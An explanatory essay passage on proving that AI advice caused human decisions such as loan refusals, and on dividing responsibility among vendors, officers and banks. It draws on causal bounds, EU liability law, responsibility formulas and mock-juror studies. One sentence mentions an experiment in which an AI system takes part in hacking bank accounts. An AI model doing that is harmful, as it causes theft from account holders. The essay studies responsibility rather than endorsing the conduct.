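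An applicant could show this with evidence that the advice also *prevents* refusals. If it prevents more than 5 refusals among the 100 applicants, it must cause more than 15 of the 30 refusals for the totals to stay the same. A vendor who claims that its model prevents harsh officers from refusing good applicants therefore helps the applicants who sue it.

If a trial finds that officers refuse 20% of applicants both with and without the advice, the advice had no average effect on refusals, but it could have caused anywhere from none to all of the refusals made with it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but here too the chatbot could have changed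 a few decisions in each direction.

The probability of necessity also measures only but-for causation. If the model's recommendation and the officer's own reasons were each enough to lead to a refusal, that probability is 0, even though the recommendation is a NESS cause of the refusal.

### Narrowing the range

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that more information about the applicant can narrow the bounds. Suppose half of the applicants in the bank's trial have high debts. The advice raises refusals from 20% to 45% in this group and lowers them from 20% to 15% among the rest. The overall refusal rates are still 20% and 30%, but for a refused applicant with high debts, the probability that the advice caused the refusal is now at least 25/45, or 56%.

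That applicant can now meet the civil standard. The vendor might reply that the applicant also missed several payments, and that the advice made less difference to people with both problems. The mathematics doesn't determine which group a court should use, and figures for narrower groups are less reliable because they are based on fewer cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds another way, using partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

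Combining a trial with ordinary records can help even more. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug that patients choose whether to take. In a trial, the death rate is only slightly higher with the drug (16 in 1,000) than without it (14 in 1,000). Records of 2,000 other patients, half of whom chose the drug, show that 2 users and 28 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

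The bank could do the same if its officers choose when to open the model's report. Suppose they open it for 500 of 1,000 applications and refuse 30 of these, and they refuse 190 of the other 500. A trial shows that they would refuse 200 of the 1,000 if they never saw the report. They refused 190 without opening it, so they would have refused only 10 of the 500 for which they did open it. The report therefore caused at least 20 of the 30 refusals, and the probability that it caused a given one of them is at least two thirds. This works only if the trial used the same mix of applications as the bank's ordinary business.

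### Rerunning the model

A vendor that has kept the exact version of its model and the applicant's file can correct the fault, rerun the model and see whether the recommendation changes. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, this shows whether the fault caused the recommendation.

Language models often give different outputs for the same input, though, so the vendor may have to compare rates. Suppose a model recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs with the fault and 20 of 100 without it. The same bounds apply, and the probability that the fault was necessary for the recommendation is at least (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds.

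A loan officer who has seen an AI system's recommendation can't forget it and decide afresh, so nobody can repeat the decision without it. The bank could show the file to ten other officers without the recommendation, but that would only show how those officers decide. It could disguise the file and give it to the same officer a year later, but by then the officer may have become stricter or the bank may have changed its policy. Both experiments are worth doing if the loan was large enough, but they only estimate how likely the officer was to refuse it that day without the recommendation.

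### Logs and stated reasons

Logs are most useful for ruling influence out. If the officer entered the refusal at 10:05 and first opened the model's report at 10:20, the recommendation came too late to cause the refusal. If the officer opened the report first, the log doesn't show whether they followed the recommendation, ignored it or already agreed with it.

A record of what someone asked an AI system can help show whether its advice changed their decision. Mehmood and colleagues had access to the logs of JudgeGPT and found that judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting. A judge who asked for clearer wording after reaching a conclusion probably didn't take that conclusion from the system, but a judge who asked which side should win might have.

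Officers can also explain their decisions. In May 2018, during the Dane County trial, a commissioner released a man without cash bail, as the assessment recommended. PBS Wisconsin reports that the commissioner described the decision as a "close call". This is useful evidence, because a recommendation is more likely to tip a close decision than an easy one. But it doesn't show what the commissioner would have decided without the recommendation.

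An officer's denial that the model influenced them is weaker evidence. Wilson and colleagues found that in some conditions the recommendations swayed even participants who considered them poor or unimportant. Officers may also have reasons to misrepresent how they decided. One who admits to following the model may seem careless, while one who made a bad decision may want to blame the software.

The best record would be a provisional decision that the officer has to enter before seeing the recommendation, as in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. If the provisional decision was already a refusal, the applicant will struggle to show that the advice caused it. The vendor will find it hard to deny that the advice caused the refusal if the officer switched from granting the loan to refusing it within a minute of opening the report.

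### Who has to prove causation

When the evidence leaves a range as wide as one third to 1, the result can depend on who has to prove causation. Usually the claimant does, and the applicant can't show from the bank's trial that the probability exceeds one half. If the vendor had to disprove causation instead, the same figures wouldn't be enough to show that the probability is below one half. The vendor would also have to prove that the advice prevents fewer than 5 refusals for every 100 applicants.

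The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products makes causation easier to prove in some cases. It treats software as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but they have some help:

- **Disclosure.** If the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence in its possession, within limits that protect trade secrets. If it does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.
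- **Typical damage.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity, for example, makes the link excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. Suppose a defect in software that reads scans makes it miss a certain kind of tumour, and a doctor who was given its output misses one too. This is the damage we would expect from such a defect, so the court would probably presume causation. The manufacturer could reply that the doctor never looked at the output, or would have missed the tumour anyway.

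The third presumption may help claimants less than it seems to, because the directive's articles don't define "likely". If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption doesn't help a claimant who can show only a one-in-three probability.

The directive also doesn't cover the refused loan, or the loss of a job or a flat. It provides compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data.

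One reason for these rules, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person". They know more about how the software works, but they may know no more than the patient about what the doctor was thinking. The hospital often has the logs, and defendants must disclose only evidence they have. A patient who sues only the manufacturer may therefore receive the model's test results but not the record of when the doctor opened its output.

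The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have covered claims based on fault, including some for losses that the product rules exclude. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The presumption would have helped a refused applicant connect the vendor's fault to the output, which the vendor can test by rerunning its model, but the applicant would have had to prove without that help that the output influenced the officer's decision.

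Colorado's presumption of material influence does cover that second link, but only for the purposes of Colorado's own act.

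## From being a cause to bearing a share of responsibility

An applicant who proves that a recommendation caused a refusal may still want to know how much responsibility the vendor, the officer and the bank each bear. The tests of causation can't settle this, because they give only a yes or a no. Halpern compares two elections, one won by 11 votes to 0 and the other by 6 to 5. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, everyone who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory in both, but a voter in the close election seems more responsible for it. Similarly, a recommendation and the signature that approves it without review are both causes of a refusal, however we divide responsibility between the vendor and the officer.

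Several theorists have proposed numerical measures instead. They don't have to agree with Moore that causation itself comes in degrees, since responsibility could come in degrees even if causation doesn't.

### Counting the changes

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern defined an input's degree of responsibility for a result as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the input pivotal. An input that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 6–5 election every winning vote is already pivotal, so N is 0 and each voter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 election five other people would have to switch before a vote became pivotal, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

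If a panel of five independent members refuses a loan 5 to 0, two other votes would have to change before any one member's vote decided the outcome, so each member's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the model and the officer both favour refusal, each has a degree of 1/2 when either is enough to refuse the loan, and 1 when both are needed.

These numbers measure how close each input came to being decisive. Shares would add up to 1, but the panel's five degrees add up to 5/3, and those of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6. A court therefore could not use the degrees directly to divide a sum of money.

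The main objection is that the formula counts a change as one change, however large it is. In the earlier bank example, applications with 50 or more risk points are refused, and the main model gives an applicant 90 points while the spelling tool gives 1. Changing the main model's score to 49 makes the spelling tool pivotal, so N is 1 and the tool's degree is 1/2. Its degree would be the same if it had also given 90 points.

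Halpern accepts that the definition is "naive" and discusses some variants. One gives each variable a weight, but somebody then has to choose the weights. Another considers how many of the possible changes would make the input pivotal. If the main model's score can be any whole number from 0 to 100, only one of the 100 other scores would make the spelling tool pivotal, so its degree falls to a much more plausible 1/100. Halpern also cites experiments suggesting that people consider both how many changes are needed to make the input pivotal and how many ways there are to do it.

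The degree of responsibility ignores what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting:

degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Suppose an officer signs a refusal without reading the file, believing that the model wrongly recommends refusal in 2% of cases like this one. If the recommendation is wrong, the signature has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the wrongful refusal, so the officer's degree of blame is 0.02. But the vendor had warned the bank that the figure is 30% for applicants with common surnames, and this applicant has one. The officer's degree of blame is therefore 0.30 if it is based on what they should have known.

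Both figures depend only on what the officer could have expected, so neither changes if this refusal turns out to be wrong. The measure is therefore better suited to a bank deciding whether to discipline the officer than to a court deciding who should compensate an applicant.

### How much of the decision the output leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that Chockler and Halpern's formula applies only to a known set of actions and a known outcome. Someone designing a system needs to know how much the person will contribute on average. Their measure uses entropy, which is 0 when a result is certain and 1 when it is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. The person's responsibility is

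H(D | A) / H(D)

where H(D) is the uncertainty about the decision and H(D | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's output. The ratio is the part of the uncertainty that the automation doesn't explain.

Suppose half of the bank's decisions are refusals, so that H(D) is 1. An officer who always follows the model scores 0, because the recommendation removes all uncertainty about the decision. Now suppose the officer rolls a ten-sided die for each application and reverses the recommendation whenever it shows a 1. The remaining uncertainty is

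−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

and this is also the officer's score. Other ways of deciding lead to some surprising scores, if we assume that disagreements are equally common in both directions:

| How the officer decides | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Always follows the model | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |
| Reverses the recommendation at random 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Reverses it in exactly the 10% of cases where it is wrong | 0.47 |
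| Never looks at it, but agrees with it 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |

The officer with the die is responsible in one sense. Some applicants got a different decision because the officer chose to roll a die, and those refused a loan for this reason can fairly blame the officer. But the officer deserves no credit for supervising the model. A rule requiring officers to score at least 0.4 would treat this officer the same as one who catches every mistake.

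People may also change their behaviour once they know how others will measure their responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh their other goals, such as a shorter journey, against a penalty for being responsible for a collision. A loan officer who had to reach a target responsibility score could do so most easily by rolling a die to decide on applications.

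The officer who never looks at the recommendation is a more serious problem for the measure. The model has no influence on this officer, who should score 1 if the score is meant to represent the person's causal contribution. The officer scores only 0.47 because the officer's decisions and the model's recommendations are based on the same file and usually match. The formula measures how well the output predicts the decision, not how much the output affects it.

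Douer and Meyer present their measure as a tool for designers. In their model of a weapon system, a person always makes the final decision to fire. If the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, a rational person relies on it so heavily that their score on the measure falls below 20%. Douer and Meyer therefore emphasise that requiring a "human in the loop" does not ensure that the human contributes much.

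Because the score is an average, it also can't show how responsible the officer was for a particular refusal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added measures for single past events.

### Testing the measure

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), the same researchers tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors and decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. Each student worked with one system that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87% of the time. The researchers made the rectangles harder to tell apart for half of the students, so that those students were about as accurate as the weaker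 system and the others were about as accurate as the stronger one.

| Students | System | Predicted score | Measured score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was far off in only one case. The less accurate students should have left nearly everything to the better system, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. They ended up less accurate than the system alone. A high score can therefore mean the person is making the decisions worse. If the students had been real inspectors, it would be reasonable to hold them responsible for the defects they let through by overruling a correct warning.

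*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the formula to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor shows that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month a sensor fails and the operator washes a tank that still contains milk, but judging by the dairy's figures, there are about 3,900 correct alerts for each false one. Even when the operator suspects that the tank is full, it is 99.8% likely to be empty. Washing a full tank costs about 5,000 shekels and stopping to inspect an empty one costs 750, so the cheapest policy is to obey every alert, and the formula gives an operator who does so a score of 0.

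The researchers then asked five employees about an imagined case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the imagined operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor considered the imagined operator fully responsible, and the quality manager and finance chief gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues compare this to observers' known bias toward attributing too much to a person and too little to the person's situation.

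The managers had a reasonable argument, though. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to check. The calculation includes only two options, obeying the alert and climbing the tank, but a phone call would have taken almost no effort. The score of 0 also doesn't mean that the operator's action made no difference, since the milk would have survived if the operator hadn't pressed the button.

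### Shares that add up

The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to the whole. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, and Meir Friedenberg and Halpern used it in 2019 to divide a group's blame among its members. The share of participant i is

sum over groups S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of participants, s is the number in group S, and v(S) is what that group achieves alone. For a refusal, we can let v(S) be 1 if the bank would still refuse when only the members of S act as they did, and 0 otherwise. The formula is then easier to apply than it looks. We add the participants one at a time, in every possible order, and each participant's share is the fraction of orders in which their arrival produces the refusal.

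For example, suppose a refusal needs the officer's signature and a low score from at least one of two vendors, and both scores are low. The signature and the two scores can come in six orders. The signature completes the refusal in the four orders where it doesn't come first, so its share is 4/6. Each score completes the refusal only in the one order where the signature comes first and that score comes second, so each score's share is 1/6.

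| Case | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and signature both needed | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Recommendation or officer's own view is enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Independent panel votes 5 to 0 | 1/3 each | 1/5 each |
| Signature needed, with either of two low scores | Signature 1, scores 1/2 each | Signature 2/3, scores 1/6 each |

In the first row, with one vendor, the officer's share is 1/2. In the last row, the bank has bought a second model that gives the same result, and the officer's share rises to 2/3 while the first vendor's falls to 1/6, although neither has done anything differently. It would be strange to make the officer pay more of an applicant's damages, and the first vendor less, because the bank bought another model.

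*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) raises another objection from earlier work, that the Shapley value can assign the most blame to whoever contributes most to a task, even when this seems unfair to a hard-working team member.

### Comparing with a person working alone

Qi and colleagues consider a system in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a person. They compare it with a person who decides every case without the model. The blame for introducing the model is

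max(0, P(wrong decision with the model) − P(wrong decision by the person alone))

which they then reduce if the model saves time or money. If the bank makes wrong decisions on 8% of applications with the model, and officers working alone would do so on 5%, the blame before the reduction is 0.03. If the model brings errors down to 4%, there is no blame, even though some applicants will suffer mistakes that an officer wouldn't have made.

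The researchers hold a person responsible for a mistake if the person would also have made it working alone and the AI system flagged the case. Otherwise, they hold the AI system responsible, along with whoever designed the rule for flagging cases.

Under this last rule, an AI system can be responsible for an outcome that it could not have changed. Suppose the model refuses an applicant without flagging the file, but the officer would have refused too, so flagging would have made no difference to the applicant. Qi and colleagues accept that their rule may seem counterintuitive in such a case. They defend it as a standard of behavior, under which an AI system should always consider whether asking a person might help.

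That is a sensible rule for designing a system, but it concerns fault rather than causation. In *Barnett*, the hospital fell below the standard of care but was not liable, because proper treatment would have come too late to save the patient. A court that used this rule to award damages would be abandoning the requirement of causation for AI systems only.

The rule also overlooks officers who defer to a bad recommendation. Suppose the model flags a file for review and suggests refusing the loan. The officer reads the file and follows the suggestion, but would have granted the loan without it. Because the mistake was avoidable, the rule holds the AI system and the designer responsible but not the officer, even though the model flagged the file and the officer had the chance to correct the recommendation.

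### When an AI system could be morally responsible

All these measures can assign a number to a piece of software. Whether software can be morally responsible for anything is a separate matter, and Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes three conditions for it:

- **Control.** The agent had control over its action. For current AI systems, Beckers treats any action that results from the program running correctly as being under the system's control.
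- **Causation.** The action caused the outcome under his Counterfactual NESS definition.
- **Knowledge.** The agent believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely. If no action could do that, it is enough that the agent believed another action would have made it less likely to be a *cause* of the outcome.

The second part of the knowledge condition covers agents who know that the harm will happen anyway. Beckers's example is a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot. Holding fire would not save the victim, but a member who shoots is still responsible. Otherwise, if every member were equally certain, nobody would be responsible for the death.

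Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility:

increase in the probability of the outcome + α × increase in the probability of causing it

The formula compares an action with the best alternative, and α is the weight we give to causing the outcome ourselves. Suppose the model's recommendation or the officer's vote is enough on its own for a refusal, and the officer votes to refuse. If the officer thought the model was 90% likely to recommend refusal, then by their own estimate their vote raised the probability of refusal only from 0.9 to 1, so their degree of responsibility is 0.1 + α. If they thought it was only 10% likely, their degree is 0.9 + α. Beckers leaves the value of α open, so two people could use his formula and disagree completely about how much it matters that the refusal was likely anyway.

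His conditions are better than Qi and colleagues' rule at handling a file that the model doesn't flag. The model's decision caused the refusal, even if the officer would have refused too. So the model is responsible unless it believed that passing the file to the officer would have made a wrongful refusal more likely. That exception seems right, since there is nothing wrong with keeping a file from someone who is worse at judging it.

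However, the knowledge condition will exclude many systems. A credit model that scores an applicant's file has no beliefs about what the score will lead a loan officer to do, so it would not be responsible for a refusal even if it met the other two conditions. An AI agent that predicts how people will respond to its advice is a more plausible candidate for responsibility.

### How people divide the blame

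*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, on mistakes by two-member teams that processed bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story gave no reason to think either member was more at fault. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person.

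This happened even when participants imagined being the human member, so they were blaming themselves. The results suggest that people hold an AI system less responsible because they think it has less freedom to act as it chooses. Their beliefs about whether it had a mind did not explain the effect.

People may blame a human more than an AI system even when the AI system gives the orders. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports an experiment in which a person and an AI system swapped roles in a story about hacking bank accounts for money. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than an AI system that had made an equivalent contribution.

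People shift some responsibility to advisers, and only slightly less to AI systems than to humans. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) used a scale on which a higher score meant more responsibility for the adviser and less for the person who decided. When the person followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI system. Participants did not punish people less for following a human's advice than for following an AI system's.

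### Doctors who follow or reject the advice

Studies of mock jurors show that it also matters whether the person agreed with the AI system. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

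Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with new American participants and with Germans, including doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so doctors' opinions matter more there than jurors' do. The table shows the average ratings when the AI system recommended the standard dose:

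| Participants | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 0.51 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 0.72 |

All four groups preferred the doctor who accepted the advice, but that doctor also gave the standard dose, which would look reasonable even without an AI system. The versions where the system recommended the high dose are therefore more informative. Doctors who rejected that advice gave standard care, yet no group rated them clearly better than doctors who accepted it. The AI system's recommendation seems to have roughly made up for the departure from standard care.

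The American difference shrank by more than half between 2020 and 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues treat their results as a successful replication, which is fair for the overall pattern. But attitudes may have changed again since 2023, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what a jury would do now.

Other experiments involve a radiologist who misses something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In a case about a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the system had found it. Telling participants how often the system's all-clear results were wrong reduced the 50% to about a third.

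The radiologist makes the same mistake in all of these versions, and the system's correct warning doesn't make that mistake any more of a cause. The warning could be evidence that the radiologist was careless, but as with the warnings about forged payslips, that depends partly on how often the system raises false alarms. Jurors can't judge that without knowing its error rate.

The order of the work can also affect how people judge responsibility. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a study in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where an AI system correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist found nothing. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.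 Recording a first opinion, which helps show whether the AI's advice changed a decision, may therefore also protect the person who records it.

These verdicts could change how doctors behave. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that disagreeing with an AI system is becoming too risky for radiologists, who may order unnecessary tests to be safe. If people learn that agreeing with the system is safer, they will agree more often, and its output will have more influence on their decisions.

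### Comparative fault in court

Courts divide responsibility without any of these formulas. Tort law has a doctrine of comparative responsibility, which Douer and Meyer mention as a model for sharing responsibility between people and machines. The court first decides whose fault was a legal cause of the harm, using the yes-or-no tests. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then assigns each of those parties a percentage of the responsibility.

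Suppose the refused loan forces the applicant's shop to close, at a loss of 100,000. A jury assigns 50% of the responsibility for the loss to the vendor for its faulty model, 40% to the bank for skipping its review, and 10% to the applicant for ignoring a letter asking them to confirm their debts. The applicant's share reduces the award to 90,000.

If the applicant's share were 55%, they would still recover 45,000 in California, but nothing in most American states, which bar claimants who were mostly at fault. A few states still bar claimants who were even slightly at fault.

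The rules also differ on who pays if the vendor is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full 90,000 from the bank, which must then try to recover the vendor's share. Under several liability, the bank pays only its own 40,000 and the applicant bears the rest of the loss.

The percentages depend on more than causation. The American Law Institute's Restatement on dividing liability lists two main factors: the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware they were of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. Chockler and Halpern's degree or a Shapley share could at most inform the second factor. In *March v Stramare*, the trial judge held the drunk driver 70% responsible for hitting the parked truck, a division the High Court restored.

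An AI system bears no share of the responsibility itself, because it is not a legal person and has no money. The vendor that built it or the bank that used it is responsible for its part in the decision. The bank is usually responsible for the officer's part as well, since employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work. Dividing responsibility between the system and the officer therefore often means dividing it between the vendor and the bank. If the bank built the system itself, the division does not affect how much the applicant can recover.

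The division of responsibility can also matter less to the injured person when the claim is for harm caused by a defective product. Under the EU's 2024 directive on defective products, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act contributed to the damage, although a court may reduce it if the injured person was at fault. A patient harmed by defective scan-reading software could therefore recover full compensation from the manufacturer, even if a careless doctor contributed to the injury.
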